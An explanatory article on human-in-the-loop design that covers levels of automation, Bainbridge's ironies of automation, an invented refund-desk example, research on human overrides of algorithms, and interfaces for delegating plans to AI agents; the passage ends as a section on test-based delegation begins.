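# Human-in-the-loop design: letting AI fill in the details or decide alone

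## What human-in-the-loop design decides

Human-in-the-loop design is the part of building an automated system that determines which decisions people make, which ones the system makes, and how people learn the results of both. Engineers worked on it for undersea robot arms, chemical plants and cockpits long before people could delegate tasks to language models, and designers of AI systems still use much of their vocabulary.

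Suppose a woman asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by operating other software, to book her a train. She wants a refundable ticket for no more than $80 that gets her to Boston before ten on Tuesday. The agent compares a few dozen departures, picks a train and a seat, and pays. She never sees most of those choices and would not want to. This is delegated execution, in which people set the goal, limits and examples, and the system makes the detailed choices within them.

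An unsupervised decision is a consequential choice that takes effect without a person having made it, set limits on it or checked it. Suppose an online marketplace uses a model that scores sellers for signs of fraud and closes accounts automatically, and it closes the shop of a man who sells secondhand cameras. No employee selected him, defined what justifies a closure or reviewed his file first.

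The two cases differ in whether a person settled the part that mattered. The number of choices the machine made doesn't separate them, since the booking agent made dozens and the marketplace model made one. A case can also move from one kind to the other without any change to the software. If the marketplace's staff write a rule that three confirmed counterfeit listings close an account, and the program only counts the listings, then people have set the terms for the closure even though nobody reads the file. If the traveller types only "sort out Tuesday" and the agent cancels her meeting because the trains are expensive, the agent has made an unsupervised decision.

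Three common terms describe a person's role in an automated system. With a human in the loop, a person must act, for example by approving, before the system's action takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without human involvement. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on autonomous weapons, applies the same terms to robotic weapons that fire only on a human command, those that fire under an operator who can override them, and those that would fire with no human input.

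Human Rights Watch counts a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. This applies well beyond weapons. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) likewise warn that an available takeover button does not prove effective control. An employee at the marketplace might have a screen listing 4,000 closures a night and a button marked "restore". That employee is on the loop on paper, but whether the camera seller gets any protection depends on how much time the employee has, what the screen shows, and whether the employee's manager minds the button being used.

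### Supervisory control and the ten levels

In what engineers call supervisory control, a person instructs a computer from time to time and the computer handles the moment-to-moment running by itself. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into six functions: planning, programming the computer, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Approving actions one at a time, which many people picture when they hear "human in the loop", is not a separate function. Much of the supervisor's influence comes before the machine starts, during planning and programming, or after it has finished.

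An experimental robot arm at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab in the late 1970s is a simple example of delegated execution with a human on the loop. To have the arm take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided its hand to the nut once, recorded the position and entered a short list of steps. The arm gripped the nut with a set force, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. If the nut came free, the program ended. The operator did not command each turn but could take over at any moment by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

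Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the control of remote undersea vehicles, and later researchers took from their report a ten-level scale of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale in the form that most people now quote. Condensed, it runs:

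| Level | The computer's part |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
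| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person |

Up to level 5, a person is in the loop because nothing happens until they act. At level 6, the action goes ahead unless the person stops it. If the supervisor is at lunch, the action waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6, even if both systems use the same model. At levels 7 to 9, the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in what the person learns about it afterward. A person at those levels can count as on the loop only if they can still stop or undo the action.

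The ten-level scale doesn't account for what people specify before a system acts. In the opening cases, the booking agent is at level 7 because it acts and then sends a confirmation. The marketplace model is also at level 7 if it sends staff a list of closures every morning. Yet the traveller set a goal and a price limit beforehand, while the marketplace set nothing. Zhu and Cai object more broadly to single ladders of autonomy. They would assess separately what a system has permission to change, how long its objectives and credentials last, and how directly its actions affect the world. They point out that a generated landscape can look boundless and still run inside a simulator that anyone can reset, whereas one short software call may reach a live bank or hospital.

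### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues kept the idea of levels of automation but let the level vary within a system. They divided a task into four stages, each of which could be automated to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

Two devices in an ordinary car show that a system can automate some stages and leave others to a person. A satellite navigator gathers position and traffic data and works out travel times without help, then suggests a route, but the driver does all the steering. With plain cruise control, the driver looks at the road, judges the conditions and chooses a speed, and the device only holds that speed. Which of the two is more automated depends on the stage being compared.

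Looking at the stages separately also shows a weakness in the claim that a human makes the final decision. Suppose software reads 2,000 job applications and shows a recruiter the 20 it ranks highest. The recruiter makes every hire, so the choosing stage is barely automated. But the software has already rejected the other 1,980 applicants at the analysis stage. If nobody set the criteria or checked a sample of the rejections, no human supervised those decisions.

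Some experimental evidence suggests that it matters which stage a designer automates. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people ran a simulated control task while a computer took over different parts of it. Having the computer carry out actions helped most while everything worked, but made recovery worse once the automation failed. Having it choose among the options reduced workload and gave people a better grasp of the situation, but improved results only slightly. When person and computer generated the options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. One small simulation study cannot settle how a hospital or a bank should divide its work, but the results count against assuming that giving people a share of every stage is the safe default.

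### The user's role with AI agents

The current version of the scale for AI agents bases its levels on what the user does. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show how the levels differ, they keep the agent's model and tools the same and ask it at every level to help the user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

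A user acting as an operator plans the research and does most of it, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. A user acting as a collaborator shares a plan with the agent and can rewrite it. The agent might read the reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over any part of the work at any time. When the user is a consultant, the agent leads by drafting the plan, checking its references with the user and asking which strands of the literature to follow. The user can comment, pause the agent or request changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly or take it over.

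An agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs permission for an action, such as getting past a login screen. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The difference between a consultant and an approver can be small. In one example from the Knight First Amendment Institute's web edition of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, it comes down to the format of a final report. The agent may ask a consultant what they want from the report, whereas it would choose casual bullet points itself and ask an approver to confirm that choice.

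These roles do not correspond exactly to being in, on or out of the loop. An approver is in the loop for actions that require approval and mostly out of it for everything else the agent does. The approver's control therefore depends heavily on which actions are listed as needing approval, and on the agent's ability to recognise one when it comes up, which Feng and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also worry that a disengaged approver will rubber-stamp whatever appears. Research on automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong) supports this concern.

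Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a lot if it runs unattended all day. If they are right, a company cannot explain an agent's independence by pointing to the strength of the model, because somebody chose the level of autonomy. The framework is a vocabulary, though, and they present their sketches as descriptions, with no data on which level works best for which job. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of agents that organisations build for their own use, adopts the framework's five roles, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

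Two people who agree on "consultant level" could have nearly opposite systems in mind, because the consultant is the user on one scale and the AI on another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, sets the two scales side by side. On the scale of five user roles, an agent with a consultant user takes the initiative over long stretches of work, whereas a consultant AI on the other scale contributes only when a person calls on it.

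### The irony of automation

All these schemes describe how to divide the work. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined how that division affects the people who do what is left. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation, but still leave them every task the designers could not work out how to automate. When the machine takes over the routine work, people keep the hardest cases and get less practice for them, because the routine work used to provide that practice.

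An operator needs skill, which fades without use, and also needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator responding to an alarm in an automated plant has had no such time to prepare and must act quickly on very little information.

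Monitoring a machine is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. She also argued that checking a computer's decisions can be "an impossible task". If the rules for a decision can be written down completely, a computer will apply them faster than a person can follow, and weigh more factors, so nobody can check its work as it happens. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, in which case it is unclear why the person's verdict should prevail.

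Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies and industrial experience, and it may not all apply to office decisions. Some of it depends on speed. A reactor fault needs a quick response, but an insurance claim can usually wait for a second opinion, and Bainbridge herself concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The rest applies even without an emergency, because any system that settles the easy cases and passes on the others leaves its staff with a harder job than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

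### The refund desk

In an invented example of these choices, an online shop's refund desk gets 10,000 requests a week. For each request, software gathers the order history and delivery record. An AI system analyses these and the customer's message and decides whether to grant the refund, then payment software carries out the decision. The AI gets 300 requests a week (3%) wrong, granting 200 refunds it should refuse and refusing 100 it should grant. Each error costs the shop $50, and each human review costs $2.

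The flat $50 is a simplification. A wrongly granted refund costs the shop money directly, while a wrongly refused one first harms the customer, who may complain, dispute the charge with a bank, or shop elsewhere.

With nobody in the loop, the errors cost 300 × $50 = $15,000 a week. Having a person review every request would cost the shop 10,000 × $2 = $20,000 a week, which is $5,000 more than the errors cost, even if the reviewers caught every one. If the shop could tell in advance which 300 requests the AI will get wrong, reviewing only those would cost $600.

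## Choosing which decisions people keep

The refund desk can use the kind of decision to choose what goes to a person, because it knows what kinds it makes but can't know in advance which 300 requests its AI will get wrong. Some kinds need a person far more than others. To sort them, the shop can list every decision in the process and rate how much each one needs a person.

### Listing and rating the decisions

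To make the list of decisions, someone at the shop follows a single request from arrival to close and writes down each point where a different choice would have changed what the customer or the shop got. For a refund, the list includes the obvious decision of whether to pay, along with the choice of a thirty-day return window, the amount, whether the customer must send the goods back, and the wording of the reply. It also includes early choices that are easy to miss, such as whether the software marks a customer's file as suspicious.

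Each decision then gets a rating for its stakes, meaning what a wrong choice costs anyone, the customer included. The other ratings cover whether the shop can reverse the decision, how easily someone can check it, how fast and how often it comes up, and whether people know something relevant that the system doesn't. For the refund desk, the result might look like this:

| Decision | Stakes | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Speed and volume | Do people know more? | Who decides |
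|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund policy | High; touches every request | Only for future requests | No; results take months | A few times a year, no hurry | Yes: suppliers, rivals, the shop's plans | People |
| Accusing a customer of fraud | High for the customer | Hardly | No; takes an investigation | Perhaps 20 a week; can wait a day | Sometimes: phone calls, old disputes | People |
| Granting or refusing an ordinary request | $50 per error | Refusals yes, payments rarely | Fairly | 10,000 a week, within hours | Now and then | System, under the policy |
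| Amount | Usually low | Underpayments yes | Yes; simple arithmetic | Thousands a week | Rarely | System, up to a ceiling people set |
| Wording of the reply | Low | Mostly, with a second email | Yes; read it | 10,000 a week | A little, about tone | System, from approved examples |

Adding these ratings into a single score would hide cases where one rating is enough to decide who should make the decision. Fraud accusations are rare and can wait, and a wrong one does harm that an apology won't repair, so a person should make them even if the AI is usually right. Ordinary refund requests come too fast for people to decide each one, but people can still set the terms beforehand and have the system apply them, which is delegated execution.

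Policy deserves more attention than its place in the workflow suggests. The AI's 300 weekly errors cost $15,000, or $1.50 for each of the 10,000 requests. A policy that gives away an average of $1.50 too much per request costs the shop just as much, and reviewing individual cases wouldn't reveal the problem because clerks and models would be applying the policy correctly.

Engineers have been trying since the 1950s to make this kind of sorting scientific. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a 1985 assessment that found a "general weakness of applicability" in the methods, which relied on measurements of human performance that nobody had. They think those measurements are still largely missing. The entries in the table are therefore judgements, and another business could reasonably make different ones. For a jeweller, for example,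 the amount of a refund is not a low-stakes decision.

### How people divide the work with coding agents

People who use coding agents divide decisions in a similar way, though the design of the tools presumably encourages this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

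Users who handed over more of the planning also let Claude do more between instructions. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with about eight in sessions where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

Users who understood the task better were much more likely to succeed. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the classifier judged that the user had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests or committed code. After adjustment for the type, value and subject of the work, the month, and whether the user worked in software, novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to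 7% for everyone else.

Expertise here meant knowing the particular task well. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%, a much smaller gap than the one between novices and everyone else. For the refund desk, this suggests putting someone who understands returns in charge of the policy, even if another employee knows the software better.

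These figures depend heavily on AI classifiers. Claude judged who made each decision, how expert the user was and whether the session succeeded, all from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly could have made its user look more expert than they were. Anthropic compared some labels with automatic logs, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did show code changes. It acknowledges that the classifiers are hard to validate, partly because many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard. It also left out non-interactive use and could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards. The 70/20 split therefore describes what people do in interactive sessions, but doesn't show that this split works better than another.

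Outside programming, people hand over more serious work than one would expect from the table. In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) ran for outside researchers, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of the Claude conversations it studied. But people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations, and they usually adapted what Claude produced. These results also depend on Claude's classifications, which are sensitive to how the question is worded. Still, they suggest that high stakes lead many people to keep control of the aim and the final version while handing over the drafting.

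### When the automation fails

A division of decisions that works on ordinary days may work badly when the system breaks down. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated how consistently more automation went with better results, on a scale from −1 (always worse) to +1 (always better). The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown, when people had to take the task back. The researchers called this pattern the lumberjack effect because a taller tree falls farther.

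The trade-off was sharpest where automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that included this change, the figures were +0.68 and −0.90. The second figure, for recovery, is uncertain because not all six experiments measured it. The researchers advised that where a bad recovery would be serious, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions, because making the choices helps them stay aware of the situation.

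Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex plants, doubt that these results apply to expert work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and that those four show little sign of the pattern. They tested the prediction on expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The original researchers have since conceded that the shortage of real operators was an obvious drawback. The lumberjack effect is therefore a reasonable warning for simple tasks that people learn in a few hours, but a weak basis for predicting how operators in a nuclear control room will cope.

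A refund desk is more like the students' tasks than the control room. If its AI goes down, requests can wait for a while, but clerks who have not decided an ordinary refund in a year will then face thousands. Having them decide a few from scratch every week would keep them in practice.

Leaving the choice to a person also helps less if the person relies on the same system for the facts. In a simulation described in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), software highlighted aircraft whose paths might conflict. Participants were worse at noticing when more advanced automation failed if the highlighting had failed too, apparently because they had let the highlighting direct their attention.

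The division of tasks between people and machines can also shift as conditions change, an approach called adaptive automation. *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson's meta-analysis of studies from 2000 to 2025, found that this approach reliably reduced operators' workload and moderately improved performance and safety.

### When a person and an AI do worse together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

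A company could honestly quote either number, since both describe the same experiments. A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis needs the first, because its alternative is a doctor without the AI. The refund desk needs the second, because it could let the AI run alone.

The average combines opposite results that depend on which partner was stronger. When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was stronger, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. These results fit a hypothesis from Vaccaro and colleagues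 that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI, whereas people who are bad at it override the AI when they shouldn't.

The results also varied by task: the combination did 0.27 worse than the better partner when people chose from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when they created something, such as text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since they accounted for only 34 of the 370 measured effects. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creating something combines work that needs a person's insight with routine work that an AI does well, so each partner can do a different part. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then made it again.

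Having a refund clerk re-decide what the AI has just decided is the arrangement with the poor record. Giving the clerk and the AI separate decisions, as the table does, might do better, but only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was far from statistically significant. Researchers have studied the effect of showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation much more, and found no significant difference overall.

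The experiments stop in mid-2023. Models have improved a great deal since then, so there are probably more tasks now where the AI alone is stronger and involving a person lowers average performance. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved may still be worthwhile if they catch rare but disastrous errors, even when they make average performance slightly worse.

### Whether overrides help

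It is hard to improve on a good system one case at a time. When the choice is between granting and refusing a refund, an override helps only if the AI was wrong. If every error costs $50, a clerk should override only when the AI is more likely wrong than right. The AI is wrong on 3% of all requests, so the odds that it is wrong start at 3 to 97. To bring those odds to even, the clerk needs evidence about 32 times as likely to turn up when the AI is wrong as when it is right (97 ÷ 3). News that a driver has been marking parcels as delivered and keeping them might be strong enough, but a feeling that the customer sounds honest won't be.

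In hiring, people who override systems don't usually seem to have evidence that strong. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. Turnover was expensive because the firms spent weeks training workers whose median stay was 99 days.

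Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. A manager one standard deviation above average in exceptions hired people whose tenure was about 6% shorter, even compared with managers at the same location who had similar applicants. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Introducing the test lengthened tenure by roughly 26% at a location with an average rate of exceptions, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

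Hoffman and colleagues did not assign discretion at random, and their data did not include job offers, so they could not tell a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down from one who ignored them. They therefore repeated the analysis for groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs, where refusals are a less likely explanation, and the result held. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for talent, but found no sign of this in output per hour, which they had for about a quarter of hires.

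*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a car parts retailer whose merchants could overrule a data-driven tool. Their overrides lowered profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lost money on mature and declining ones. A plausible reason is that the software has little history to learn from when a product is still growing, so a merchant's knowledge of the trade counts for more.

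Demand planners, who adjust sales forecasts produced by software, have a similar record. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) looked at more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and concluded that planners adjusted far too often. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) used data on about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of products, though large downward adjustments tended to be useful. It found little evidence that planners used relevant information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond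 to irrelevant cues.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which the online fashion retailer Zalando randomly blocked managers' overrides of its pricing algorithm. The algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can replace it with a deeper discount, but they set the same one for every country. For each override, the company's software could compare the predicted profit margins at the manager's price and at the algorithm's.

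The first experiment blocked only the half of overrides predicted to perform worst, on about 32,000 products. This raised prices by 30% and cut revenue by 60%, but profit on those products rose by an estimated 237%. The second covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of the prediction. On the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. That average combined opposite effects, because blocking the overrides with above-median predictions reduced profit. Managers added valuable knowledge in some cases and made expensive mistakes in others, and a fairly simple forecast could be used to partly separate the two.

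### Asking people for what the system lacks

An override replaces the system's whole answer, even when the person has only one piece of information the system lacks. Suppose software predicts from past sales that a shop will sell 500 umbrellas next week. A planner knows that a rival across the street is closing and expects this to add 80 sales. Asked for a forecast, the planner guesses 460 from memory of past sales, adds 80 and says 540. The 80 was useful, but the planner cancelled half of it by guessing badly at what the software had already predicted from sales data. If the shop had asked only how much to adjust for news the software lacked, the forecast would have been 580.

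Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call the second question the private information adjustment. They prove in a simplified model that asking it leads to more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, as long as people make random errors; without such errors, the two methods are equally accurate. The advantage grows as people become less consistent in using the data the algorithm already has, and shrinks as they become less consistent in using their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these results, though neither group had as much private knowledge as a professional would.

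*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports supporting evidence from an experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still calculated what to stock. Across 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. This gain and the 5.77% loss from overrides come from separate experiments, and no single trial here compared the two arrangements directly, so the results don't establish that people should adjust inputs and leave outputs alone. The later experiment also confirmed that a more accurate forecast need not bring more profit, so a business that tests such a change should measure the result it wants.

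### The case for taking people off individual decisions

If a system decides better than the people who can overrule it, letting them overrule it makes the results worse. The evidence from hiring and car parts fits this, as do the experiments in which the AI was the stronger partner. The people affected by the decisions also have an interest in consistency. An applicant whom the test rates green can lose a job because one manager prefers someone else, even though another manager would have accepted the same application. Removing the override ensures that like cases are treated alike and frees staff to work on policy, where one good decision improves thousands of cases. People can still supervise the system by writing the rules, checking the results and switching it off.

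The argument for removing all overrides is strong, and mostly right for ordinary refunds, but overrides that do harm on average can still include some worth keeping. Zalando tried something close to removing them all in its second experiment and found no significant gain in profit, because it lost the good overrides along with the bad. Merchants at the car-parts retailer also did better than the tool on growing products. A business that can tell beforehand where its staff improve on the tool will do better by keeping those overrides and blocking the rest.

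The studies were also unlikely to observe the failures that people most want a human to prevent. Zalando's experiments lasted 15 and 13 days, on prices that already had limits against sudden changes. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe failures elsewhere, when algorithms set prices unsupervised. Sellers' software that tracked competitors' prices pushed a textbook to $23 million. Another mistake priced thousands of products at a penny and cost small vendors up to £100,000 each. A person glancing at either price would have known it was wrong. But a fixed price limit would have caught both mistakes more cheaply, and people who watch a reliable system all day often miss its errors.

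Decisions also have effects that length of stay and profit don't measure. A model that identifies fraud more accurately than any clerk can still accuse an innocent customer who has no one to explain herself to. Bainbridge's point about lost practice also applies to offices, since clerks who never handle a case will eventually know too little about refunds to write a sensible policy.

The refund desk could let clerks overrule the AI if they write down the fact it lacked. When a clerk writes "depot flooded, tracking wrong since Thursday", the shop can correct every request that depends on that tracking data, including those from customers who didn't contest the first refusal.

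## Instructing the system with goals, plans and examples

A shop that lets an AI system handle ordinary refunds still has to tell the system what a good refund decision is. The shop could state an aim, list the steps, show past decisions to imitate, or write a formula that scores the results.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, lists five ways for a supervisor to instruct automation. Miller had uncrewed military vehicles in mind, but all five work for a refund desk:

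| Instruction | At the refund desk | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Settle every request correctly within a day" | Reach it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | "Check the order, then the delivery record, then reply" | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | "Don't ask anyone to send back opened food" | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
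| Requirement | "Quote the rule behind every refusal" | Do it, or report that it can't |
| Priorities | "One false accusation is worse than ten undeserved refunds" | Choose whatever scores best on those values |

Goals and plans lead a system to act differently when something unexpected happens. If the carrier's tracking site is down, a system with a goal can look for the delivery record elsewhere, while a system with a plan should stop and report. A goal therefore suits work where any reasonable method will do, and a plan is better when the method matters. Miller recommends using priorities when people must give orders well in advance, to cover situations they can't foresee.

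### Calling a play

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed instructing machines the way a coach calls a play, giving a team a goal and a rough method in a few words. Their system, Playbook, holds a library of named plays. The operator and the software share a model of how each play breaks down into smaller tasks, so the operator can give orders in as much or as little detail as the situation allows.

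Miller describes a prototype for planning missions by uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator picks one of three plays, such as "airfield denial", which the software defines as flying in, attacking and flying out. The operator then has to add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. When they press "Finish Plan", a planning program works out the rest or reports that the mission is impossible, for instance because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections can produce a workable plan for several aircraft. An operator who cares how the aircraft approach can open that part of the play, choose a formation, and leave everything else to the planner.

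In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in a simulated game of capture the flag with up to eight robots a side. Plays raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People did better still when they could both use plays and steer robots by hand, though their workload rose slightly. Flexible control helped people who supervised four robots, but the benefit disappeared at eight, perhaps because choosing how to give each order takes attention. In *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness*, Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), including Parasuraman, judged that tests in this fairly simple game had only partly validated the idea, and called for tests in realistic military scenarios.

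A short instruction works only if the machine shares the assumptions behind it. Miller's *Trust and Delegation* (2014) uses the example of American football's "Hail Mary" play, a long, desperate pass. The captain doesn't have to tell players not to shoot their opponents, although shooting them might help the play succeed. Miller calls these unspoken rules a "backplane" and considers them a limit on delegation, because nobody can be sure how a machine's backplane will interact with their instructions.

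Language models supply far more background knowledge than the planning software of 2014 did, but they don't know a company's unwritten rules and can miss written ones. A developer interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) described an agent's plan that depended on a connection the company's network didn't allow. The constraint was documented deep in another team's wiki.

### Plans that people can edit

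With Playbook, people wrote the plays in advance. A current AI agent can write a new plan for each request and show it to the user, who corrects it instead of writing one. HULA, a coding agent that works inside a company's issue tracker, plans which files to change, and an engineer must approve the plan before HULA writes any code.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets researchers take over parts of an AI agent's plan. They write a request in a working document and get back a list of steps. They can rewrite a step, assign it to themselves or the agent, correct its output and run the later steps again. For example, a researcher might let the agent search for papers, add three that it missed, and then have it summarise the whole set.

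Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers tried Cocoa, which lets users edit the agent's plan, and an ordinary chat window with the same underlying agent. On a five-point scale, their median rating for ease of steering was 4 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. They spent about a third of the session reading the agent's output with Cocoa, compared with over half with chat, and spent more of the session correcting it. The editable plan gave them more control, but their ratings of how useful the results were did not differ significantly in this small study.

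Waypoint is for developers who want to approve a plan and then let the agent work alone. It separates the plan into assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria, and marks whether each assumption rests on evidence in the code. A developer can reject an assumption, comment on a single line or add a test that the finished work must pass. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers each plan one new feature with Waypoint and another with the planning mode built into Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents then carried out all 32 plans with no further help.

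Developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising with Waypoint, compared with 8.2 minutes without it. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times with Waypoint and 6 times without it, and corrected or added required behaviour 15 times compared with 7. The agents followed 31 of the 33 checkable commitments that developers had added to Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 added to ordinary plans. These proportions are only roughly comparable because the two sets of commitments were different. Waypoint also changed several things at once.

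Every finished program passed the tests of what the original request required, and so did 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan. Agents therefore didn't need a plan to get the basics of these two well-specified features right. The plan mattered for details the request had left out, such as how many days deleted items should stay recoverable. That suggests using plans for large or loosely described jobs and skipping them for small fixes, which is roughly what the developers said they would do. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) avoided part of the problem by usually giving agents only small, well-bounded tasks on production software.

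People can also trust a flawed plan because it looks plausible. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Three of the assistant's plans were correct and three had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct each action as the assistant took it, do both, or do neither. Across tasks and groups, 75% to 97% of participants judged correctly whether to trust a plan that had started out correct, but only 3% to 27% did so for a plan that had started out flawed.

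Editing the plans didn't make people better at judging them. It did help with one flawed plan, which combined two currency trades into a single step. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. But editing lowered the average quality of all three correct plans, because people damaged steps that had been fine.

Even with a perfect plan, the assistant got the result wrong in 235 of 717 cases, usually because it filled in a wrong detail or tried an invalid action. Current agents make fewer such mistakes, but better plans won't help people notice the flawed plans that remain. In the Waypoint study, developers were more willing to let the agent run after using the richer format, although they scored no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

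### Writing the test and leaving the code to the machine

If people can describe a correct result precisely enough for a computer to check, they can write the check and let the computer search for anything that passes, without having to review a plan.

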